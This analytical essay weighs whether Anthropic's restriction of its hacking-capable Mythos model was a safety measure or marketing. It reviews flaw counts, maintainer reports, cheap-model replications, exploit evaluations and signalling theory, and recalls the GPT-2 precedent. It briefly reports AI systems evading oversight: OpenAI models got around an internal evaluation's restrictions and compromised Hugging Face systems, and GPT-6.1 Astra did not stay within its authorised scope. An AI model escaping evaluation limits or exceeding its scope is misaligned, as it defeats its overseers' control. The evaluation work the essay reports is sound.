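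Anthropic later published totals for Glasswing that partly answer Khlaaf. Mythos had reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of those and judged about 1,590 (90.6%) to be real, a false-positive rate of 9.4%. Ottenheimer, who writes flyingpenguin, set out these figures and complained that the headline total of 23,019 was the model's own unchecked output, and that humans had looked at only about 8% of it.

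He is right about that, but the same numbers are fairly good for Anthropic. The 6,202 reports would include at least 2,000 real flaws if only about 9% of the 4,450 unchecked ones were real. The total would fall short only if the unchecked reports were drastically worse than the checked ones. Mythos has therefore very likely found thousands of real flaws. It is less certain that thousands of them are of high severity, because a real flaw can be milder than the model rated it. The totals also can't show how many Anthropic already had on 7 April.

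The claim about every major operating system and browser is also only partly confirmed. Anthropic's April examples included flaws in the operating systems OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux, and Mozilla has since confirmed a great many in Firefox. These are good evidence for a wide range of targets, but they don't cover every major operating system and browser.

### What Firefox and curl found

The people who maintain a program are well placed to judge reports of flaws in it, since they know the code and have to fix it. The most favourable account from maintainers is Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model, had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148.

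The 271 flaws surely existed. Mozilla was collaborating with Anthropic, but a browser maker has little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own browser. Mozilla did not say how severe they were, though, and *Firefox zero day Mozilla says Claude Mythos found 271 bugs*, a post on a site for programmers and a weaker source, reports that some of the findings were weaknesses in secondary defences rather than complete ways to break in. The jump from 22 to 271 is also not a clean comparison of two models, because Mozilla did not say whether both searches covered the same code or whether it spent the same amount on each.

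Mozilla's engineers, who have spent years studying the work of top security researchers, judged Mythos "every bit as capable" as those researchers. They had found no type of flaw that people could spot but Mythos couldn't, and had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. This is the best outside support for Anthropic's claim about how Mythos compares with skilled humans, although it is one team's judgement and not a test under equal conditions.

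The least favourable account comes from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. He accepted an offer of access to Mythos but never received it. Someone else with access used Mythos to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the results, according to his blog post *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). The report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. The team classed another as an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives that described behaviour curl's documentation already explains.

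Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and he saw no evidence that Mythos found problems better than they did. He added that curl was only one program and that the earlier tools had already found the easier bugs. But he also said that modern AI tools find security flaws significantly better than traditional code analysers do.

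Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and also concluded from the curl scan that earlier AI tools seemed to have already found everything Mythos could have found. But other vulnerabilities may have remained. In late May, with half the release cycle still to go, Stenberg reported that curl's next release would fix twelve confirmed vulnerabilities, including the one Mythos found. If many of the other eleven were in the code when Mythos scanned it, Mythos missed them. A single scan is a weak test of a model, and the curl result may reflect how briefly Mythos searched as much as how well it can search.

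The curl team's experience also shows how much a false-positive rate depends on what counts as false. Epoch AI counted the ordinary bug as a false positive, which makes four false positives out of five instead of three. The gap is much larger in daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, where Stenberg describes 45 reports from a scanning tool. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong. So 40 of the 45 (89%) were false as security reports, but only four (9%) were false as bug reports. The Mythos scan shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, since it also listed about twenty ordinary bugs with hardly any false alarms.

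Publicly recorded flaws rose steeply across many companies after Mythos appeared. Epoch AI counted high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and OpenAI was paying for a similar effort. An older model might also have found many more flaws with that much money behind it, so Epoch AI considered it unclear how much better Mythos was at finding them on a fixed budget.

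Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage might be fewer false positives and better judgement of severity. Cloudflare, another company that used the model, had also noticed the low number of false positives. Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, likewise told The Star (*Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated*, 2026) that Mythos helped experienced practitioners reduce false positives, though Cisco was a launch partner, so his opinion is not independent. Such an advantage could matter more than a longer list of flaws to a team that already has more reports than it can check.

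### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

Within days of the announcement, Stanislav Fort of AISLE tested whether Mythos was needed to find the software flaws Anthropic had showcased. AISLE is a startup with its own AI system for finding such flaws, so it competes with Anthropic and had a commercial interest in the answer. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how Fort cut out the relevant code for each flaw, added some background about what the code does, and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight models that anyone can download and run.

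All eight models, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, detected the FreeBSD flaw, which Fort called Anthropic's flagship result. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model worked out the whole problem, another got most of the way, and the rest missed important parts. Qwen3 32B correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but described the flawed OpenBSD code as robust. Fort concluded that ability in cybersecurity is "jagged", meaning no single model is best at every task, and that the system around a model matters more than the model.

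*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Fort's test gave the models a great deal of help, including the right section of code and hints about what was wrong with it. Anyone searching a whole program has to find that section first, and in a program the size of curl, one function might be 50 lines out of 176,000. Anthropic needed about a thousand runs, costing just under $20,000 in total, to find the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen lesser problems. Fort acknowledged that his experiments did not show that open models could find and exploit such flaws from start to finish.

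But Fort argued that if a model is cheap enough, a company doesn't need to know where to look, because it can divide the program into pieces and run the model on every one. The cheapest of his models cost less than a two-hundredth of what Anthropic charged for input to Mythos. Anthropic's method also relied partly on dividing up the work. Its researchers pointed each copy of Mythos at a different file, starting with the files that the model had rated most likely to contain interesting bugs. Any company could do the same with another model. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second report on small models that reached similar conclusions.

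Scanning everything also produces false alarms. A reader named Chase Brower gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models on both versions, three times each. Every model found the flaw in the original code every time. On the repaired code, 12 of the 18 answers were wrong, and only one model was right all three times.

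These errors are false positives, and at scale they waste a lot of reviewers' time. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but also flags one in five of the sound functions will produce about 2,000 false alarms, so only about one report in 200 will be worth reading. That error rate is still much lower than the one in Fort's test. The test used repaired code, which closely resembles flawed code, so models would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary functions. Even so, a cheap model needs something else to check its findings.

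Fort agreed and said the surrounding system has to catch the errors. AISLE has evidence that such systems can work. From mid-2025 it found more than 180 flaws that outsiders validated, including 15 in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. But AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its record doesn't show that small models are enough. In a later article, AISLE compared public credits for discoveries and reported that a University of California, Berkeley project ranked it first in the world in three of eight categories. AISLE acknowledged that this comparison leaves out undisclosed findings, which in April made up almost all of Anthropic's.

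A fair comparison would test Mythos and a system of cheap models on the same complete program with the same budget, then count the real flaws each finds and the hours people spend on false alarms. Fort's experiment was much narrower, but it undermines the impression that only a model like Mythos could recognise these flaws.

### From flaws to attacks

Writing a working exploit for a suspected flaw proves that the flaw is real. Epoch AI suggested that this partly explains why Mythos produced few false positives. In Fort's test, none of the small models found Mythos's solution to the hardest part of the FreeBSD attack. Several proposed alternatives, but nobody tested them.

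Anthropic's strongest evidence was on exploits. Carlini and colleagues asked the models to exploit Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had already patched. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos produced 181 working exploits. The researchers also ran their models on roughly a thousand open-source projects and used a five-level scale to grade the worst failure each model could cause. Mythos reached the highest level, full control of the program's behaviour, on ten targets. Earlier models never got past the third level.

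These tests compared Mythos only with Anthropic's own models, so they couldn't show whether it was ahead of its competitors. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provided some of the missing evidence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April, Mythos became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Opus 4.6. Mythos also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level security puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

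In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The rise from three to six on the first attack could therefore be chance, though the success on the second simulation makes a real improvement more likely.

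The institute's networks were also easier targets than most real ones. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute gave Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but couldn't say for sure whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones.

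Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws, into a single index. It estimated that the version of Mythos given to Glasswing participants was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos's lead is uncertain, but two outside organisations using different methods agree that Mythos was a large advance on earlier models.

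The institute's results also support the claim that Mythos can carry out attacks on its own. The claim that it finds flaws "without human steering" needs some qualification, because people at Anthropic chose the programs, wrote the instructions and designed the procedure for dividing up the files and rechecking the reports. Mythos then did the searching by itself.

The claim about untrained users has much less evidence behind it. Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. They did not say how many engineers had tried and failed. The Star quoted an unnamed person as saying that Mythos found more with simpler instructions than earlier models needed, which is consistent with Anthropic's account. Neither the institute's evaluations nor Epoch AI's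 review included a controlled trial with novices.

Anthropic also said that it had not explicitly trained Mythos for these skills, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Only someone with access to Anthropic's training records could confirm this. If the claim is true, any company that builds a better coding model may also end up with a better hacking model.

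### How soon others caught up

Anthropic predicted in April that similar abilities would soon spread, and it was right. By May, GPT-5.5 had completed the institute's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result Mythos had achieved a month earlier.

Sceptics of Anthropic's larger warning argued that Mythos could not have been so dangerous, because GPT-5.5, a comparable model, had launched without a cyber catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of them were comparing GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos, which was very close to it, and that the version Anthropic gave to its partners was much better at writing exploits. The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5 is therefore some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it doesn't show what the stronger model would have done.

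The public release of Fable 5 in June didn't test Anthropic's claims about Mythos either, because Fable 5 had safeguards that Mythos 5 lacked. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to make models of this class widely available once it had better safeguards. Whether danger was the real reason for the original restriction is a separate question. Epoch AI forecast that if Mythos's abilities became widely available, companies would have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

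Stenberg's experience suggests how hard that would be. In late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, double the 2025 rate, and he was spending almost all his time on them. Most were good reports from researchers who used AI. But he dated the start of the increase to around March, so AI had already changed security work for curl before Anthropic announced Mythos and warned of such changes.

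## Is restricted access a safety measure, a marketing device or both?

Independent tests supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos was far better than earlier models at attacking software. But no test of a model can show why its developer kept it off the market, because safety and profit can both favour that decision.

### The case for marketing

Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous to release, and got news coverage for a product that almost nobody could buy. In *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times, the columnist Parmy Olson called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and noted that the warning came with a slick video. She also admitted that it was hard to judge the warning without access to the model. That lack of access helps a seller because it makes people curious about the product and keeps them from being disappointed by it.

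Warnings like this carry little commercial risk. Martin, one of two experts quoted in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, said that organisations rarely lose money by predicting disaster. A company that does so is proved right if the disaster happens and can credit its own precautions if it doesn't.

The restriction also let Anthropic alone decide who could use a tool that large companies wanted. AIChief's *Anthropic's Mythos*, which retells a TechCrunch report, quotes the software engineer David Crawshaw, who called the safety argument "marketing cover" for selling the best models only through large corporate contracts. He thought this would also stop small laboratories from distilling them, or training a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Crawshaw predicted that by the time the public could use Mythos, a newer model would be available only to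 big customers. He was partly right. Anthropic still reserves a less restricted version for approved organisations, but since June it has sold the public a version of the same underlying model.

Anthropic may also have had too few chips to serve everyone. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that the company can't sell what it lacks the computing capacity to produce. Amodei has said that Anthropic did not plan for its growth in the first quarter of 2026, when revenue more than tripled. *Claude Mythos 3 Capabilities and Additions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the model's price, five times that of Opus 4, may reflect the real cost of running it on hardware that doesn't quite suit it. If so, a public launch would have taken chips away from customers already paying for other models.

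Olson named a share sale as a possible motive in April. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June, eight weeks after announcing Mythos. Its shares, offered at $83, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company and some existing holders sold about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering ever. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, adds that the underwriters could buy up to 147 million more. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that the shares closed the first day just above $97.

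Another $26 billion came from a private sale to six companies, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Three of the buyers, Broadcom, Microsoft and Nvidia, had been launch partners in Project Glasswing, and a fourth, Alphabet, owned Google, which had been one too. Amazon, which owned another partner, held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Several of the companies best placed to vouch for Mythos therefore stood to gain if investors thought highly of Anthropic.

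### The case for safety

Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maintainers privately and give them time to fix it before publishing. Anthropic applied the same practice to a tool that finds flaws. mtslive's *The Day After Mythos* describes Glasswing as an effort to strengthen critical infrastructure before open models gained similar abilities.

Restricted access gave defenders a useful but short head start. Developers had patched almost none of the flaws Mythos had found when Anthropic announced it, so a public release that day would have given attackers the tool too. The restriction gave Mozilla time to repair Firefox. But GPT-5.5's results in May show that Anthropic could not have kept such abilities from spreading for long.

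Restricting the model also cost money. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, argued that a company must have a good reason to leave so much revenue "on the table", and Amodei has said that withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic commercially. He would have reason to say so whether the motive was safety or marketing, but it is hard to believe that the company lost no revenue.

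A responsible developer can't wait for complete proof of danger, because the proof might be a successful attack. If Anthropic had thought that releasing Mythos publicly had a one-in-ten chance of causing enormous damage, a delay of a few months could have been the right decision, even though the alarm would have been false nine times out of ten. A false alarm is therefore weak evidence that whoever raised it was dishonest.

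Sceptics emphasise how quickly Anthropic changed course. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that the company went from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. That timing is consistent with the plan Anthropic announced in April. It would also be consistent with wanting a few weeks of mystery before a launch, and the short delay limited the revenue the company gave up.

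Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, an essay in a technology business newsletter, combines the two explanations. It accepts that the cautious release may have been justified and that Anthropic believes its own warnings, but it also points out how often the company's safety decisions suit its business. With Fable 5, for example, Anthropic began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, even for business customers who had been promised no retention. Anthropic said this would help it catch jailbreaks, but the data would also be valuable for training future models if the company ever changed its stated policy against using it for that. People inside a company can sincerely believe a safety argument and still be slow to notice its weaknesses when it makes them money.

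### Why admitting a danger can persuade

Olson also suggested that AI companies gain credibility by talking about the dangers of their own products. Psychologists call a message that includes points against its own case "two-sided" and have studied such messages since the Second World War.

In *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949), Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield played American soldiers one of two radio talks arguing that the war against Japan would be long. One talk gave only reasons to expect this, while the other also mentioned reasons to expect a short war, such as American naval strength. The talks were about equally persuasive overall, but the two-sided talk worked better on men who had expected a short war and on those who had finished high school, while the one-sided talk worked better on men who already agreed. Neither talk mentioned possible help from the Soviet Union, and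 soldiers were more likely to notice the omission in the talk that seemed to cover both sides.

A later meta-analysis, *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (O'Keefe, 1999), pooled the results of many experiments and found that two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones if they answered the objection they raised, and less persuasive if they did not. In advertising, however, messages that left the objection unanswered made the seller more credible but did not clearly sell more. Another meta-analysis, *Two-Sided Advertising* (Eisend, 2006), also found a larger effect on the seller's credibility than on what people intended to buy.

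The Mythos announcement resembles the more persuasive kind of message, because Anthropic raised a danger and offered Project Glasswing as the answer. But calling a model dangerous because it is so capable is hardly admitting a fault, since the warning also promotes the model. Anthropic's September disclosure that its models misbehaved in tests was a real admission, and it is harder to explain as advertising.

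None of these experiments tested AI companies' announcements. They also show only that a confession can persuade people, not that it is true, and a company could publish the same announcement whether it was sincere or calculating.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows when an audience can learn from a speaker who has an interest in what it believes. The paper studies cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify. Such messages can carry some information if the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's, but the information is coarse.

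Their best-known example can be adapted to AI. Suppose a model's danger lies anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows the value. The public wants its precautions to match that value, while the company always wants them 0.1 higher, perhaps because alarm brings it attention. The company can credibly send only two messages, "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. People who hear "high" learn only that the danger is between 0.3 and 1, so they prepare for the midpoint, 0.65. If the company wanted precautions at least 0.25 too high, people would learn nothing from its warnings.

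Actions can be better evidence than words if they are easier for people who have the quality they are meant to show. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined employers who can't see which applicants are productive. Education in his example teaches nothing useful, but productive people find it easier to get. If employers pay enough for a qualification, productive people will get one and others won't, so employers can use it to tell them apart. If education were equally hard for everybody, both groups would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it, however hard it was.

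A company that withholds an AI model loses revenue whether the model is dangerous or harmless, so the loss doesn't show that the model is dangerous unless the company also has more to gain from withholding a dangerous model than a harmless one.

### When does withholding a model reveal anything?

A simplified calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows when outsiders can learn something from a restriction. Let *b* be the value of the publicity a company gains by withholding a model and *c* the revenue it loses. Let *h* be the liability it avoids if the model is dangerous, including lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Withholding a harmless model is worth *b* − *c* to the company, and withholding a dangerous one is worth *b* + *h* − *c*.

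The company withholds only dangerous models if *c* is greater than *b* but less than *b* + *h*. The invented figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | *b* | *c* | *h* | Gain from withholding a harmless model | Gain from withholding a dangerous model | What the company withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary launch | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | −300 | 700 | Only dangerous models |
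| Too few chips | 200 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | Both |
| Share sale ahead | 600 | 500 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | Both |
| Huge demand, ample chips | 200 | 1,500 | 1,000 | −1,300 | −300 | Neither |

When computing power is scarce, a company loses less revenue by withholding a model because it couldn't have served many more customers anyway. A coming share sale makes the publicity from withholding it more valuable because that publicity can now affect the share price. Either change can make it profitable to withhold a harmless model, and then outsiders learn nothing from the restriction about whether the model is dangerous. The restriction may still protect people if the model is dangerous, so it can be a good safety measure even when it is poor evidence of danger.

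The last row also shows that a company that considers only money will sell a dangerous model if it is lucrative enough. A company that also cares about harm to other people would include that harm in *h*, and so would hold back more often.

Developers are often unsure whether a model is dangerous. If the company thinks the probability of danger is *p*, it withholds the model when *b* + *ph* is greater than *c*. In the ordinary launch, it withholds the model when *p* is above 30%. If *c* were 250 instead of 500, that threshold would fall to 5%. When a company would lose little by delaying, a restriction may therefore mean only that it sees a small chance of danger.

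### Mythos and three OpenAI cases

For Mythos, *b* could easily have been larger than *c*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Anthropic itself issued about 956 million of the shares in the offering. If the fame of Mythos raised the offer price by 1%, or 83 cents, it brought the company about $0.8 billion. The Tech Portal's revenue figures imply sales of about $11.5 billion in the second quarter, or roughly $8 billion over the nine weeks before Fable 5 came out. If selling Mythos to the public would have increased those sales by 10%, the delay cost about the same amount. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether either percentage is realistic, but even a small effect on the share price could have made up for a substantial loss of sales.

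Anthropic's gifts do little to change this. The $100 million in credits for Glasswing participants was less than 1% of one quarter's revenue, and the credits also introduced large customers to an expensive product.

Anthropic gave Mythos to dozens of organisations and let the UK AI Security Institute test it, which counts against the marketing explanation. These outsiders could have exposed a bluff within weeks, embarrassing the company months before its share sale. In the calculation, the risk of exposure lowers *b* for a harmless model but not for a dangerous one, which is the kind of difference that makes a signal informative. Giving outsiders access was therefore better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than denying access to the public.

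If talk of catastrophe sold shares, Anthropic would have had reason to emphasise it in its prospectus. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the 335-page prospectus does mention "existential risks to humanity" and spends 93 pages on things that could go wrong. But Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted there, noted that companies going public commonly list a great many risks. After a close reading, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. That suggests its executives did not expect fear to attract investors, though they may still have wanted investors to hear that Mythos was exceptionally capable.

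OpenAI has also limited access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. Biological misuse could make *h* very large. But its natural customers are laboratories and drug companies, which OpenAI can vet before selling to them, so *c* is probably small. The restriction makes sense for safety, but outsiders can learn little from it about how dangerous the model is.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it sold the model commercially but said it would limit the full cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI lost only the revenue from those functions, and it publicized how powerful they were by announcing the limit. Unplanned events are better evidence of danger than an announcement like this. In July, OpenAI's models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according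 to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

In the month of the Astra launch, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This case fits the marketing explanation worst. OpenAI gave up all sales of the model, and customers don't want to hear that a product exceeds its instructions, so *b* may have been negative. The loss was limited, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. A model that overstepped its scope might also have sold badly. Even so, the decision is better evidence that OpenAI saw a real problem than either of its access restrictions is.

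### Do warnings serve to secure favourable rules?

Critics also accuse AI companies of using warnings to shape the law. A rich company can afford mandatory tests more easily than a start-up, and limits on open-weight models would remove its cheapest competitors. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones in September.

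David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* recounts. Amodei replied that Anthropic supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, only after it exempted all but the biggest developers. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups, but it doesn't address the charge about open models, since some of them come from large companies.

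Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of American companies' calls to slow development was "very suspicious" because cheaper Chinese open models were undercutting them. She believes the companies have both safety and commercial concerns. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute also thinks many of their fears are genuine, but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

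Anthropic's record on open models is mixed. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), it declined in July to sign a letter supporting them, though Google, OpenAI and dozens of others did. Amodei responded that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models. He described less capable ones as a public good and said that stopping American companies from using Chinese open models would do little against hostile governments. But he wanted tighter controls on advanced chips, which would reduce the danger he described and also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

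There is also a safety argument against open models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it, and users can alter it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that she thinks the harm from such altered models outweighs their value to security researchers. A company's commercial motive is a reason to examine its argument more closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

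Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down is similarly ambiguous. A joint slowdown would help the leading companies stay ahead. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after he published the call. But a company that sincerely feared the race might also keep going, because stopping alone would let competitors it trusts less take the lead.

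### What would tell the explanations apart?

Changes in access over time can indicate why Anthropic restricted a model. If the reason is safety, access should widen as maintainers fix flaws and Anthropic's safeguards improve. If the company lacks computing power, access should widen when new chips arrive. If it wants publicity, changes in access should track launches and funding rounds. Anthropic could help outsiders tell these reasons apart by saying in advance what would end a restriction.

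Who gets access is also evidence of why it is restricted. If the purpose is safety, maintainers of important software should get access even if they can't pay. Anthropic's donations to open-source security groups fit this, but its failure to deliver access to Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, does not.

A company worried about danger should also welcome expert testers, even when testing is inconvenient. Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which cites the Financial Times. The institute tested the next version before its release, so this one refusal proves little. Repeated refusals would count against the claim that access is restricted for safety.

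Outsiders can also watch whether a company's account of the danger changes with its interests. Shortly after Fable 5 came out in June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to it and to Mythos 5, apparently because someone had found a jailbreak. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone but disputed the order, saying the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Stratechery notes how odd this looks from a company that had warned so loudly in April. The two positions are compatible, because a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 is much less dangerous than unrestricted Mythos. But Anthropic's account of the danger suited its interests both times, since the alarm in June threatened its sales.

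Internal documents would be more direct evidence. Moran reports that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers for allegedly building models they knew could cause catastrophic harm. If the case gets far enough, the court could order the companies to hand over records of what executives thought and when.

On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing its systems and would not give in to business pressure. The best test of that promise will come when Anthropic has plenty of chips and no shares to sell. According to The Tech Portal, the co-founders and the largest holders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, so until late 2027 they will have a personal interest in publicity that raises the price. If Anthropic holds back a profitable model after that, marketing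 will be a much less convincing explanation.

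## What does a disputed warning cost the warnings that follow?

OpenAI withheld a language model called GPT-2 seven years before Anthropic withheld Mythos. OpenAI later released it, little visible harm followed, and critics still mention the episode when an AI company calls a model dangerous. If disputed warnings make people less willing to believe later ones, GPT-2 should be one of the clearest cases.

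### What OpenAI did with GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence or two, the model could write a page of fairly coherent prose, though it sometimes made mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement, listed ways people might misuse such a model, including fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI published a small version and a technical paper but withheld the full model, its training data and the training code.

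The company called this decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It did not call GPT-2 too dangerous to release in the announcement. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and said it wanted to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

OpenAI then released the model in four sizes over nine months. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

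| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A list of possible misuses |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told it they had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

The original announcement promised only a further public discussion after six months, not a staged release. MIT Technology Review described the staged release as a revised stance that OpenAI adopted in May.

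Research during those months showed that misuse was possible. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected the model's articles. By November, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. But readers gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave the next largest, so releasing it seemed to add little danger. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no cases of either, and it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

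OpenAI could not have kept such a model out of circulation for much longer. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) describes how two master's students with no experience of language modelling built a full-size version with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They published it before OpenAI published its own. Their substitute for the training data OpenAI had withheld was still getting nearly 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

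### The objections in 2019

Academic researchers mostly disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. In an article reproduced by Zeus News, a machine-learning researcher expected that any of dozens of laboratories could build something similar within a month or two, so he saw no point in one of them holding back. But he accepted that fabricated text was a real danger and that OpenAI's staff may have been sincerely worried.

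Other critics objected to how little outsiders could check. The digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment, and that withholding the model kept independent researchers from studying those risks. OpenAI had briefed journalists in advance, but Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted by The Next Web, said that no researchers he knew of had seen the large model. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, told critics they were not confident the model would do more good than harm, according to VentureBeat.

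Seven years later, people made nearly the same complaints about Mythos. But Anthropic had given the model to dozens of outside organisations, and could point to specific flaws and working exploits.

### How people remember it

Many people remember OpenAI calling GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", which is a stronger warning than the one it gave. The Independent attributed that phrase to the company the day after the announcement, in Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019). Wired used a similar phrase, and The Guardian told readers in a headline to brace for "the robot apocalypse". OpenAI's representatives later explained that they had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but had been unsure that it was safe, and had been worried about text generators in general. The Next Web still held OpenAI partly responsible, because its email to journalists had mixed news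 of one model with a discussion of whether to release models at all.

By 2026, press accounts mostly repeated the headline about OpenAI's 2019 announcement instead of what the company had announced. The Indian Express' *Mythos shock* quoted "too dangerous to release" as a warning from Dario Amodei, OpenAI's research director in 2019, and called the concerns "somewhat overblown". Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* also says OpenAI declared the 2019 model too dangerous, although it argues that people should not dismiss Amodei's warnings.

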